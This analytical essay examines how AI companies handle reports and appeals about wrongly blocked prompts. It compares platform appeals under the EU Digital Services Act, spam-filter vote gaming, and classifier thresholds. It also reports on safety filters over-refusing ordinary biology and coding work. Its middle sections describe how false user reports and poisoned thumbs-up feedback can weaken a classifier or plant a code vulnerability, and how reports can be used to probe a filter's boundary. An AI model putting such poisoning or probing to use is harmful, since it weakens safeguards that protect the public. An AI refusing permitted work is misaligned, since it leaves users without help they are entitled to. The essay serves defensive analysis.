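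The two sides are most likely to disagree this much when the facts are close to the legal standard. Clear cases settle, whichever side they favour. If both sides have the same amount at stake and estimate their chances fairly accurately, the model predicts that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials, regardless of how many of the original disputes had merit. If a court adopted a stricter standard, the win rate would hardly change, because the parties would expect stricter rulings and settle different cases.

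There is no reason to expect a 50% overturn rate for platform appeals, because the user alone decides whether to appeal, appealing costs little, and the platform doesn't usually bargain. Content ID is closer to the model that predicts 50%, because the rightsholder can concede early. Uploaders won 54% of their Content ID appeals in the second half of 2023, but TorrentFreak reports a success rate of 75% for 2025. The 2023 rate may have been close to the prediction by coincidence, especially since a rightsholder's silence also counts as a win for the uploader at this stage.

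The more general lesson about selection does apply to appeals: as with reports, the result depends on who complains. Let w be the share of decisions that are wrong, a the share of wrongly treated users who appeal, and r the share of rightly treated users who appeal. If reviewers make no mistakes:

Overturn rate = (w × a) / (w × a + (1 − w) × r)

Two equally accurate platforms can have very different overturn rates, and the one with the lower rate can correct more mistakes. Suppose each makes 100,000 decisions, of which 5,000 are wrong. The first has a long appeal form, which 20% of the wrongly treated users and 1% of the others fill in. That is 1,000 and 950 people, so its overturn rate is 51%. The second has a one-click button, which 40% of the wrongly treated users and 20% of the others press. That is 2,000 and 19,000 people, so its overturn rate is under 10%, but it corrects twice as many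 mistakes as the first.

### Overturn rates under the DSA

Reported overturn rates vary as widely as this example would suggest. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the law began to apply. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compiled the reports of the largest platforms for the second half of 2025 and found that they fully or partly reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million decided complaints. The rates for individual companies were:

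| Service | Overturn rate |
|---|---|
| SHEIN | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 9.6% |

The overturn rate is a poor way to compare companies' errors, though Maynard calls it "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate". SHEIN's rate is almost ten times YouTube's, but restoring a shop listing once the seller supplies a missing certificate is quite different from reviewing a video for hate speech. YouTube also seems to receive many weak complaints. It issued 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that platforms imposed in that half-year on people who repeatedly filed manifestly unfounded complaints.

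Even on a single site, the success rate of appeals depends on the procedure. In late 2023, YouTube uploaders won 66% of Content ID disputes, which rightsholders decided. For counter notifications against formal removals from the same period, YouTube checked the paperwork and forwarded only 21% to the rightsholder. It rejected explanations such as having credited the song's owner, which is not the same as having permission.

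How companies classify outcomes also matters. Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists 161 appeals over earlier user reports, of which the company approved none, rejected two and ruled 159 invalid. "Invalid" could mean that users misunderstood the process or that the company made it hard to follow. The larger platforms' figures are also open to some doubt. The consultancy KPMG compared independent DSA audits and found that the rules on content moderation drew the most negative opinions, especially the article on complaint handling.

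Few users go on to take their complaint to an outside body. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes taken to these bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. The bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the 7,770 cases they decided. The European Commission reports that they did so in 52% of closed cases in the first half of the year, counting only Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

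Maynard points out that the data can't show whether the cases that go this far are stronger or the platforms judge themselves too leniently. Platforms may also be losing by default. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, of which more than 3,300 were within its scope. It ruled on about 1,500. Jahangir, in *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, reports that it overturned more than three-quarters of the platforms' decisions, either because they were wrong or because the platform did not provide the content. The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* describes the centre's complaints about one such platform. As with Content ID, users won some cases because the other side did not respond, and the combined figure does not show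 how many.

The DSA requires platforms to publish the number of complaints but not the number of people who made them. If a few thousand professional sellers or video-makers file most of the complaints, the overturn rate mainly describes their cases. The law also lets users ask an organisation to complain for them. An experienced organisation would probably choose strong cases, which would raise the overturn rate even if the platform's decisions stayed the same.

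### What carries over to a blocked prompt

An uploader whose video is taken down loses viewers and income until the platform restores it, so a reversal is worth waiting for. A user whose prompt is blocked can reword it in seconds, accept the fallback answer or try another company's model, and would usually have finished the work or given up by the time a reviewer replied. These users have even less reason to appeal than YouTube's uploaders, who dispute about one claim in 200. Like the uploader who cuts out the song, a user who successfully rewords a prompt leaves no complaint.

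Reversing a decision matters more when its effects last. Users can't fix a banned account, a rejected application for verified access, or a filter that stops a customer's product every day by rewording a prompt. For these decisions, an AI company could adopt most of the platforms' procedure by giving specific reasons, having a qualified person review the appeal, answering the user, and perhaps involving an outside body. The outside body would need staff who can safely handle material about weapons or cyberattacks, so it would be harder to set up than one that reviews deleted posts.

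For single blocks, the statement of reasons is probably the most useful part. Article 17 requires the facts and the rule behind a decision, while Claude's notice may name only two broad subjects. If the notice identified the file or message that triggered the filter, users could send much more accurate reports. Attackers would also learn from this detail, so a company might reasonably give it only to verified users.

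A six-month deadline for complaints would be hard to combine with Anthropic's 30-day limit on keeping most Fable prompts. The company would have to keep everyone's prompts longer or let users save the disputed prompt when they complain, as its feedback buttons already allow.

Granting appeals whenever nobody responds would be dangerous for a safety filter. A rightsholder who ignores a Content ID dispute will probably lose some revenue. But a company that lifted blocks whenever its reviewers fell behind could release instructions for a weapon, and the people at risk would have had no chance to object. Its reviewers therefore have to judge each case against the policy, which takes more work but makes a reversal better evidence of a mistake than most wins on Content ID.

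The platforms' experience also supports tracing individual errors to their cause. A news channel once added NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover to Content ID, which then made claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's own. Uploaders could have disputed these claims one at a time, but when YouTube removes a faulty reference file, it releases every claim based on that file, including those nobody disputed. A safety filter's errors can also share a cause, even though the filter has no reference file to delete. If a user reports a block triggered by a git commit hash, correcting how the classifier treats commit hashes would help every programmer whose files contain them, whereas lifting that one block would help almost nobody.

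## False reports from people the filter rightly blocked

If one report about commit hashes can change how a filter treats every programmer's files, a false report could have equally wide effects. Someone whose request for malware the filter rightly blocked can file a report like anyone else. Most invalid reports are probably sincere. The hypothetical filter receives 95 of them a day, and many of the people who send them may not know the policy or may disagree with it. Deliberately false reports are harder to handle because their senders can adapt to what reviewers accept.

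### What a false report can achieve

The simplest reason to file a false report is to get one request through. A person who asked how to grow a dangerous pathogen might claim to be a vaccine researcher. This rarely works with a report button, because pressing it doesn't lift the block. Lying makes more sense in an appeal or an application for verified access, which is one reason companies check applicants' identities.

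A more ambitious attacker wants to shift the filter for everyone. If many reports describe a type of malware as harmless and the company trains its classifier on them, the next version may let that malware through for all users, including those without an exemption.

An attacker may also file reports just to get information. If the company tells each person whether it upheld their report, an attacker can report a series of borderline requests and work out from the replies where the boundary lies. This can succeed even if the company rejects every report.

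### The Hotmail case

Webmail providers faced this problem more than 15 years ago. Hotmail let users rescue a message from the junk folder by marking it as "not spam", and Microsoft used these votes to adjust its filter. In June 2010, Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and several other people and businesses under the CAN-SPAM Act, the US law on commercial email. Writing for Microsoft, Scarrow (2010) alleged in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, Microsoft alleged in its complaint that they moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes.

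Claburn (2010), in *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*, reports that one defendant allegedly supplied the accounts for as little as $15 per thousand. Another business offered to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups, for as little as $2 per thousand.

According to Microsoft, the defendants pursued all three aims. Their fake votes made the filter more lenient towards their mail. An associate of Mizhen also contacted Microsoft and argued that the messages could not be spam, since so many users had moved them to their inboxes. Microsoft's staff, who could have corrected the filter, believed this and unblocked the messages. The defendants also joined two Microsoft feedback programmes under false pretences, which gave them detailed data about their own mail.

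Microsoft had already sued Mizhen over Hotmail spam in 2003, and he had agreed to pay $2 million and stop. If the new allegations were true, the settlement did not deter him for long. Virus Bulletin (2010), a computer security publication, reminded developers whose filters learn from users' votes that spammers can also vote.

### Finding accounts that vote together

Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) named this practice "vote gaming" in *Spam or ham?*, a study of four months of voting data from a large webmail provider. The spammers they described broke into accounts and used automated programs to vote "not spam" on the spam those accounts received, so the filter took longer to block the internet addresses that sent it.

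Existing detection methods could not find such accounts. A stolen account may have a real owner, years of normal activity and only a few suspicious votes, so it can look innocent on its own. Ramachandran and colleagues therefore used clustering, which groups accounts that behave alike. A single "not spam" report for an obscure sender means little, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence when thousands of accounts keep reporting mail from the same obscure senders as "not spam".

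The method detected 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. It was nearly ten times as effective as earlier clustering methods, which looked for accounts that send spam. But at that false-positive rate, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000 of them and ignore their votes.

### How far the comparison holds

Someone who controls a large network of fake accounts could also use it to send false reports. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have described a campaign that used such a network to send false reports.

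Spam filters depend on votes because spam is largely a matter of what people want to receive. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007) examined messages that could reasonably count as either spam or good mail, and that users often disagree about. An AI company, by contrast, has a written policy that settles most questions about what to block. If 10,000 users reported that a recipe for nerve gas was harmless, a reviewer could reject all of the reports based on the policy.

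In other ways a safety filter is more exposed to false reports than a spam filter. A mass mailing reaches many people, so honest votes on it can outnumber the fake ones. A blocked prompt usually concerns only the person who wrote it, and that person wants the answer. Email users also complain when fake votes let unwanted mail into their inboxes. But people who get forbidden answers from a weakened safety filter wanted them, so the company would have to discover the mistake through its own tests or after someone had caused harm.

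Sending a false report is riskier than casting a false vote. A webmail account can vote once it has received spam, but a user normally has to send a forbidden request and get blocked before they can use a report button. OpenAI reviews accounts with a pattern of flagged requests. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn, slow down, suspend or ban users whom it suspects of breaking the rules. An attacker who sends 300 false reports therefore gives the company about 300 chances to notice the accounts involved.

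### Hostile feedback in model training

False feedback can do the most damage when a company trains on it without checking it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models. The simulated attacker could only write prompts and rate the answers, like an ordinary user. The attacker used prompts that sometimes made the model produce a chosen falsehood, and gave the answer a thumbs-up whenever it did.

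In one experiment, the team trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples of feedback, including 200 hostile ones that promoted made-up facts about the "wag", an animal that does not exist. The model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company relying on such a test would probably not have noticed the attack.

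Adding ordinary feedback gave little protection. In an experiment with false financial news, the model chose the falsehood 73% of the time when trained with 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, up from 34% with no hostile examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that hostile examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback mostly concerns other things and doesn't cancel them out. A rule limiting user feedback to 1% of the training data would have allowed this attack.

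The effect was usually much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 2,000 hostile examples out of 5,000, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. With 5,000 out of 10,000, it gave the poisoned answer 16% of the time. Code was an exception. After training with 200 hostile examples, the model included a particular security flaw in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding tasks. The team thinks this is because feedback can more easily strengthen a model's existing tendencies than teach it something new.

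Hillel and colleagues did not test safety classifiers. Their stronger results, on multiple-choice questions and code, may be the more relevant ones here, because a classifier also chooses between two things it already does, blocking and allowing.

Most of the experiments used KTO, a training method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, much like clicks on a thumbs button. The team also tried DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, one preferred over the other. The paper calls the effects comparable, but DPO's were much smaller, about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. In both setups, the user's rating became the training label without being checked. A company is much less exposed if its reviewers label the text themselves and ignore the user's rating. Commercial systems may have other protections, which the study could not test. Anthropic says it may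 train its models on thumbs feedback, but its help pages don't explain how it screens out hostile ratings.

### What reviewers let through

Judging each report on its content removes most of the advantage of sending many. Suppose the invented company normally receives 295 reports a day, 200 of them valid, and an attacker adds 300 false ones in one day. If the company only counted reports, the attacker's would outnumber the valid ones. If a reviewer instead reads the blocked text and wrongly accepts 2% of the attacker's reports, only 6 get through.

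Six false labels a day would still add up to 180 in a month, close to the 200 hostile examples in the experiment with the invented animal. The error rate may also be higher than 2%, since an attacker would choose requests near the boundary, where reviewers disagree most. If reviewers wrongly accepted 20% of those, 60 would get through each day. Merging near-identical reports would reduce 300 copies of one request to a single label, but attackers can use a language model to vary the wording, so the company has to group reports by meaning as well.

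False reports take time to review, even if reviewers reject them all. At five minutes each, 300 of them would take one person 25 hours, or about three working days. Valid reports have to wait in the meantime, which can delay repairs to the filter. A language model could sort the reports much faster, but attackers might write explanations designed to make it accept false ones. Giving the model only the blocked text would be safer.

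### Limiting what each account can do

The company can also limit how many reports it accepts from each account. If the 300 false reports come from 10 accounts and the company accepts at most three a day from each, reviewers have to read only 30. The limit does nothing against 300 accounts that send one report each. It can also hurt honest customers, such as a security firm whose 50 employees share one API account. They may run into 50 different errors but could report only three a day. Higher limits for organisations the company has checked would reduce this problem.

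Another option is to give more weight to people whose earlier reports were accurate. One simple score is:

Weight = (reports upheld + 1) / (reports reviewed + 2)

A new account starts with a weight of 0.5. After eight reports, the weight is 0.9 if reviewers upheld them all and 0.1 if they upheld none. The company could review the highest-weighted reports first. This works well against accounts bought in bulk the day before. It works less well against stolen accounts like those in Ramachandran and colleagues' study, which may have good records built up by their real owners. A patient attacker can also earn a high weight by sending accurate reports for a while.

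Reputation weighting is meant to protect the company from attackers, but it can also cause reviewers to miss reports from new users. Of the invented company's 200 valid reports, 180 come from developers and 20 from people with health questions. Suppose 100 of the developers' reports come from accounts with an earlier report that reviewers upheld, but only one of the health reports does, because people with health questions rarely report anything. If reviewers are short of time and read only reports from those accounts, health questions make up about 1% of the valid reports they read, compared with 10% of all valid reports and 70% of wrongful blocks.

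Anonymous users have a similar problem. Because Anthropic strips user IDs from thumbs feedback, reviewers may have no history to consult. If the company gave known accounts priority, anonymous reports would always come last. It could instead replace each ID with a random code that stays the same across reports. Reviewers could then see that 50 reports came from one account without learning whose it was. But a code that links a person's reports over several years would reveal more about them than unlinked reports would.

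To avoid shutting out newcomers, the company could use the weights only to decide the order of review and reserve some review time for a random sample of first-time reports. An accurate report from a new account should produce the same training label as one from an established account, because the sender's reputation adds little once a reviewer has read the text.

### Telling an attack from a real fault

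Looking for coordinated accounts is the most direct defence against a network. *BotGraph*, a study of detecting such networks, describes spammers who used infected computers to sign up millions of accounts at AOL, Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo. AI companies may be able to find similar patterns in payment details, internet addresses or the timing of requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the amount of data taken through these attacks by 90 to 99 percent. This suggests that companies can make large abuse campaigns much less effective, but it does not show how well they would detect false reports, which need far fewer exchanges.

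Honest users can look coordinated too. When a filter starts blocking "hello", thousands of people may send nearly identical reports within hours, and some will have seen a post on social media that told them how to complain. If the company automatically discarded sudden bursts of similar reports, it would lose the clearest evidence of a serious fault. A reviewer should read a few reports from each burst before the company discards any. The company can also compare the reports with the audit sample. If reports about a topic triple while the audit finds no more wrongful blocks on that topic than before, an attack becomes more likely, although users may also have become more willing to report.

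Delaying updates gives the company time to find coordinated accounts and remove their labels before they affect the filter. It also makes attacks less rewarding, because an attacker has to wait weeks to find out whether the reports worked. But honest users also have to wait for wrongful blocks to be fixed. If the next update would prevent a tenth of the invented filter's 10,000 daily wrongful blocks, a 30-day delay would result in 30,000 avoidable ones. The company could fix software faults immediately and delay only changes that make the classifier more permissive on dangerous topics.

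Less detailed replies to reports make it harder for attackers to learn where the filter's boundary lies. The company could thank users without saying whether it upheld their reports, then announce with each update which kinds of error it has fixed. But honest users would not be told enough to decide whether to reword a request, apply for verified access or give up. The protection is also limited, because attackers can learn more by probing the filter itself, which responds to every request within seconds. Anthropic gave the risk of such probing as its reason for initially hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards, a choice it soon reversed.

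### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic has made this kind of probing more expensive. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the company did not charge developers for requests it blocked before the answer began (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). These requests also did not count toward rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given time. An attacker could therefore try one version after another without paying for the blocked attempts or using up the allowance.

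Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that on 24 September the company resumed charging in three categories. For blocks that come before any output, the rules changed as follows:

| | June 2026 | Since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Free | Charged |
| Development of competing AI models | Free | Charged |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Free | Charged |
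| Cybersecurity and all other categories | Free | Free |
| Counts against rate limits | No | Yes |

If the filter stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the request and the part already written, whatever the category. Anthropic says the new charges are meant "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards" and that it chose the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. It may change the categories as it keeps measuring those rates.

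The charge depends on how much text someone sends, so it is small for short requests. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The example blocked request in Anthropic's documentation has 412 tokens and would cost about a third of a cent, so an attacker could send 10,000 requests of that length for about $33. A biologist whose request includes 200,000 tokens of papers and data would pay $1.60 for a single block, before any discount for text the system has already processed. About 21 such blocks would cost as much as the attacker's 10,000 attempts. Attackers' prompts can be much longer than the example, but people with legitimate work may also send a lot of text. The rate limits and the risk of losing accounts probably deter attackers more than the charge does.

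People whom the filter wrongly blocks pay the same as attackers. Anthropic acknowledges that beneficial work in the life sciences and harmless work on machine learning can trigger blocks in two of the categories it charges for. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity blocks, which spares many of the developers who are blocked during ordinary debugging. Even with a low false-positive rate, most charges could still be undeserved, as the invented filter shows. Anthropic has not published the share of charged blocks that were wrongful, which customers would need to judge whether the charge is fair.

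Even that share would leave out some legitimate users. A virologist whose work falls under a dual-use rule also pays for being blocked, although the block is correct under the policy. If Anthropic keeps a safety margin in a category where it charges for blocks, it bills some customers for blocks it expected to be mistaken.

Charging may also change who reports. Customers who lose money when the filter wrongly blocks them have a new reason to complain, so a rise in biology reports after 24 September would not show that the filter had become stricter. Others may stop sending requests that might trigger the filter, so the company would receive fewer reports about the same fault.

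Anthropic gives customers a credit for part of the cost of switching to a fallback model, but its billing rules mention no refund for a wrongful block. The company could use the request identifier to match each report to its charge and issue a refund for every upheld report. Refunds would compensate honest customers and encourage them to report, but would also give attackers a financial reason to send false reports. Attackers would recover money only when they deceived a reviewer.

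## Using reports to change the filter

Once reviewers uphold a report, the company can undo a faulty release, add a narrow exception, move the threshold, or rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier. Undoing a release restores a filter whose error rates the company already knows. Retraining can change the score of every request, including the millions a day that nobody complains about, so it requires much more evidence than reports can supply.

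### Undoing a faulty release

Reports are especially useful for detecting a faulty release because their timing helps identify the cause. If complaints about one ordinary task jump within hours of an update, reviewers need to confirm only a few before engineers restore the old version.

In July 2026, OpenAI reversed a change that had made the automated reviewer in its coding tool Codex too strict. The reviewer, called Guardian or Auto-review, is a language model that checks actions the coding agent proposes. It follows written instructions, so OpenAI can change what it blocks by editing text, without retraining the model. According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, version 0.144.0 of the command-line tool contained new instructions intended to catch more dangerous operations, and the reviewer then began to treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as attempts to steal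 data. The article quotes the release note for version 0.144.2, dated 13 July, which records a return to the previous policy "after rolling back a prompting regression" (a regression is a change that makes software worse). *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026), a page on the release-tracking site Tech Dev Notes, dates the faulty version to 9 July, so the fault lasted about four days.

Such a fault can cause a sudden surge in complaints, because reports of interrupted work can grow much faster than the error rate. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after 10 in the last 50 reviews. If wrongful denials doubled from 10% to 20% of actions, and each was independent of the others, the chance that a given three consecutive actions were all wrongly denied would rise eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.8%.

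Undoing a release also loses whatever the release was meant to achieve. If the new version blocked a known jailbreak, restoring the old one would allow it again. Undoing a release doesn't fix older errors either. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* lists complaints from April to July about a different part of Codex, the classifier that looks for cyberattacks. Restoring the reviewer's instructions would not have resolved those complaints.

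The cause of the Codex problem in February 2026 is less clear. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a subscriber reports that Codex suddenly became slower and felt different on 12 February. The subscriber turned on detailed logs and found that the older GPT-5.2 had answered. Other users attributed this kind of rerouting to a bug that had wrongly flagged some accounts for cyber abuse, and believed that OpenAI had since fixed it. OpenAI acknowledges in its guide to the cyber-abuse checks that they can flag harmless work, but does not mention a bug, so that explanation rests on users' reports.

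OpenAI had also warned of errors that were not bugs. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published a week earlier, it told developers that its safeguards might affect their work "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". A participant in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity". The complaint would read the same whether a bug or a cautious threshold had caused the rerouting, and undoing a release would fix only the bug.

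The subscriber's more informative detail was that the rerouting apparently came back even though they had verified their identity, which OpenAI offered as the way to regain access. This suggests a fault in how the system handled verified accounts, although a misclassification could look similar. Engineers could check the account's settings and the classifier's score to tell which it was.

### Adding a narrow exception

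If the software works as designed but keeps making one recognisable mistake, engineers can add an exception for it. For example, if reports show that Git commit hashes trigger the weapons filter, engineers could have the filter ignore the hashes when it scores a request.

Attackers could try to use the exception by hiding text in fake commit hashes. A standard hash has 40 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, which is enough to encode 20 letters of text, so a hundred fake hashes could hold 2,000 letters. Engineers could reduce the risk by having the filter ignore only hashes that match a real commit in the project the user has open.

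Even a small exception needs to be very safe. Suppose hashes cause 20 wrongful blocks a day, and the company considers one miss as bad as 10,000 wrongful blocks. The exception is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than one extra miss every 500 days. A cautious company would also remove the exception once a retrained classifier could handle hashes without it, because a long list of old exceptions gives attackers more to try.

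Exceptions work badly for ordinary words. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* lists terms that seem to trigger Codex's cybersecurity classifier, such as "token", "payload" and "authorization". The list draws on users' bug reports, so it may not describe how the classifier works. But if "token" were the problem, an exception for it would help thieves who steal login tokens as well as developers who repair login pages. The classifier would have to use the surrounding text to tell them apart.

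### Choosing the threshold

Moving the threshold affects every topic the classifier covers. The right setting depends on how likely a request is to be forbidden and on how bad each kind of error is.

The rule for weighing intruders against defenders works for any request. Let p be the probability that a request is forbidden, C_block the cost of a wrongful block, and C_miss the cost of a miss. Blocking is cheaper when:

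p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

Adding p × C_block to both sides gives p × (C_miss + C_block) > C_block. The filter should therefore block when:

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, blocking is the better choice whenever the chance that a request is harmful exceeds 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%. It can therefore be right to block a request that is almost certainly harmless, which is the reasoning behind a safety margin.

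The company can't use this limit directly as the threshold, because a classifier's score is usually not the probability that a live request is forbidden. Suppose engineers trained the classifier on equal numbers of forbidden and permitted examples. A score of 0.80 might then mean that similar text was four times as common among the forbidden examples. In the hypothetical filter's traffic, permitted requests outnumber forbidden ones by 9,999 to 1, so the odds that a request with this score is forbidden are 4 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.04%.

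That is above the 0.01% limit, so the filter should block the request if a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a wrongful block. If a miss is only 1,000 times as harmful, the limit is about 0.1% and the filter should let the request through. The conversion also assumes that the training examples resemble real requests, but examples written by a language model may not.

Reports improve the estimate of C_block and can also show how many harmless requests score near the threshold. The company can look up the scores of blocked requests that users correctly reported as harmless. If many scored just above the threshold, raising it slightly would let through many harmless requests. But the reports can't show how many forbidden requests would also get through.

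### Why a higher threshold can fail

If the company raises the hypothetical filter's threshold enough to halve its 10,000 daily wrongful blocks, detection falls from 95% to 90%. That lets through 50 more forbidden requests each day, one for every 100 harmless requests the change unblocks. The table compares this with retraining that also halves wrongful blocks but keeps detection at 95%. It measures harm in wrongful blocks, counting each missed forbidden request as 10,000.

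| Filter | Forbidden requests caught | Misses | Wrongful blocks | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 950 | 50 | 10,000 | 510,000 |
| Higher threshold | 900 | 100 | 5,000 | 1,005,000 |
| Retrained classifier | 950 | 50 | 5,000 | 505,000 |

Raising the threshold nearly doubles the total harm. It would reduce the total only if a miss did less than 100 times as much harm as a wrongful block. That might be true for simple malware that anyone can already download, so a company may want a separate threshold for each topic.

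The company can test the change before making it, because the filter currently blocks every request that the higher threshold would release. In the example, there are 5,050 such requests, 50 of which are forbidden. A random sample of 400 would include about four forbidden requests, a rate far above one in 10,001 and high enough to reject the change. The users' reports would instead support the change, since they would mostly describe the harmless requests.

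Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured the same trade-off on a small language model. They used Jev, a model that returns a probability in answer to a question set by the developer, to screen 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones from XSTest. They compared three set-ups:

| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 of 720 | 3 of 250 |
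| Block scores of 0.5 or more | 17 of 720 | 27 of 250 |
| Block scores of 0.9 or more, and check the answer for scores from 0.3 to 0.9 | 40 of 720 | 10 of 250 |

The third set-up refused 17 fewer harmless prompts than the second and answered 23 more harmful ones. The higher threshold caused the fall in refusals. Without the check on answers, the system would have refused only four harmless prompts. The check stopped seven answers to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones.

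Whether the third set-up is better than the second depends on the traffic. Refusals of XSTest's harmless questions fell by 6.8 percentage points, and answers to harmful prompts rose by 3.2 points. Applying those changes to the hypothetical filter's 10,000,000 daily requests greatly exaggerates the benefit, because XSTest's harmless questions are written to sound dangerous and far fewer ordinary requests would score near the threshold. The calculation gives about 680,000 more harmless requests allowed and 32 more misses, or about 21,000 for each miss, which would justify the change even if a miss did 10,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

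In the study, the third set-up answered only one more of the 520 blatantly harmful AdvBench instructions than the second, but 22 more of the 200 harmful XSTest questions. A company that tested a higher threshold only on blatant requests would wrongly conclude that the change let through almost no additional harmful requests.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari also searched for better thresholds. The tuned version of the third set-up did slightly better than a tuned single threshold on the prompts used for the search, but not consistently on prompts they had held back. A company that chose a threshold to fit last month's reports could likewise expect less consistent gains on later reports.

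Adjusting the threshold cannot fix every error. Jev scored a harmless question about choking an opponent in judo 0.88 and a question about how to snipe a local politician 0.47. Any single threshold high enough to allow the judo question would also allow the sniping question. To fix this, engineers have to change the scores themselves.

### Rewriting the rules and retraining

Engineers can add each wrongly blocked text to the training data, with the reviewer's label, as an example of permitted content. But a few hundred examples may teach the classifier little beyond those particular texts. They would also come mostly from developers, who report far more often than other users.

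*The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* says that the volume of feedback directly affects which errors OpenAI works on first, but it cites no statement from the company. Prioritising errors this way would again favour developers.

Alternatively, policy staff can use the reports to find rules that are too vague and rewrite them. Suppose reports show that the filter blocks people who ask what a high white-cell count means. The new rule could explicitly permit questions about lab results, and a language model could then write hundreds of these questions about different tests in different languages. The model should also write forbidden requests that contain lab results, such as a page of blood-test figures followed by a request for help growing a pathogen. Otherwise, the classifier trained on these requests may learn that any text with lab results is safe.

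After retraining, engineers have to choose the threshold again, because a score of 0.80 from the new classifier may not mean what it meant before. Before letting the new version block anything, they can run it alongside the old one on live traffic and have reviewers read a sample of the requests on which the two disagree. This can reveal new kinds of wrongful block before they affect anyone. It can also reveal forbidden requests that only the old version stops, but not those that both versions miss.

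The company can't easily prove that retraining hasn't weakened the filter. In the table above, retraining prevents 5,000 wrongful blocks a day, which together matter only half as much as one missed forbidden request. If the new classifier caught 949 forbidden requests instead of 950, the company would be worse off. A drop in detection of 0.05 percentage points would cancel the benefit, but a test on 1,000 forbidden requests has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Testing can rule out a large loss of detection, but for the most dangerous topics it can't show on its own that the change was worth making.

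### Anthropic's biology update

Anthropic's update to Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026 is the most fully described case of this kind of retraining. Anthropic said in its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The filter was much stricter on some subjects. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, most of them science questions.

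Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) describes the excessive blocking as a running joke among users. Some also reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

Anthropic's staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes, then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. They checked that it would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research while allowing more harmless uses. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The company expected the biggest improvement on everyday questions about health and education, and said that healthcare professionals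 would get more help with clinical tasks.

The 85% figure counts all fallbacks, including correct ones, so it doesn't measure the reduction in wrongful blocks. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks, 100 of them on requests that the company still wants to block. An 85% cut leaves 150 fallbacks, but the number of wrongful ones depends on how many of those 100 requests the new classifier still stops. If it stops all 100, wrongful blocks fall from 900 to 50. If it stops only 80, they fall to 70.

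The main text of the announcement gives no miss rate that would help distinguish between these possibilities. The word "generally" allows for some loss of detection, and Anthropic does not say how much it would accept. Anthropic's diagram of the update shows the filter's boundary moving towards the dangerous end of a scale, leaving a smaller safety margin. A higher threshold would move it in the same direction. Anthropic says the classifier also became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. This is plausible after such extensive retraining, but outsiders would need miss rates from before and after the update to confirm it.

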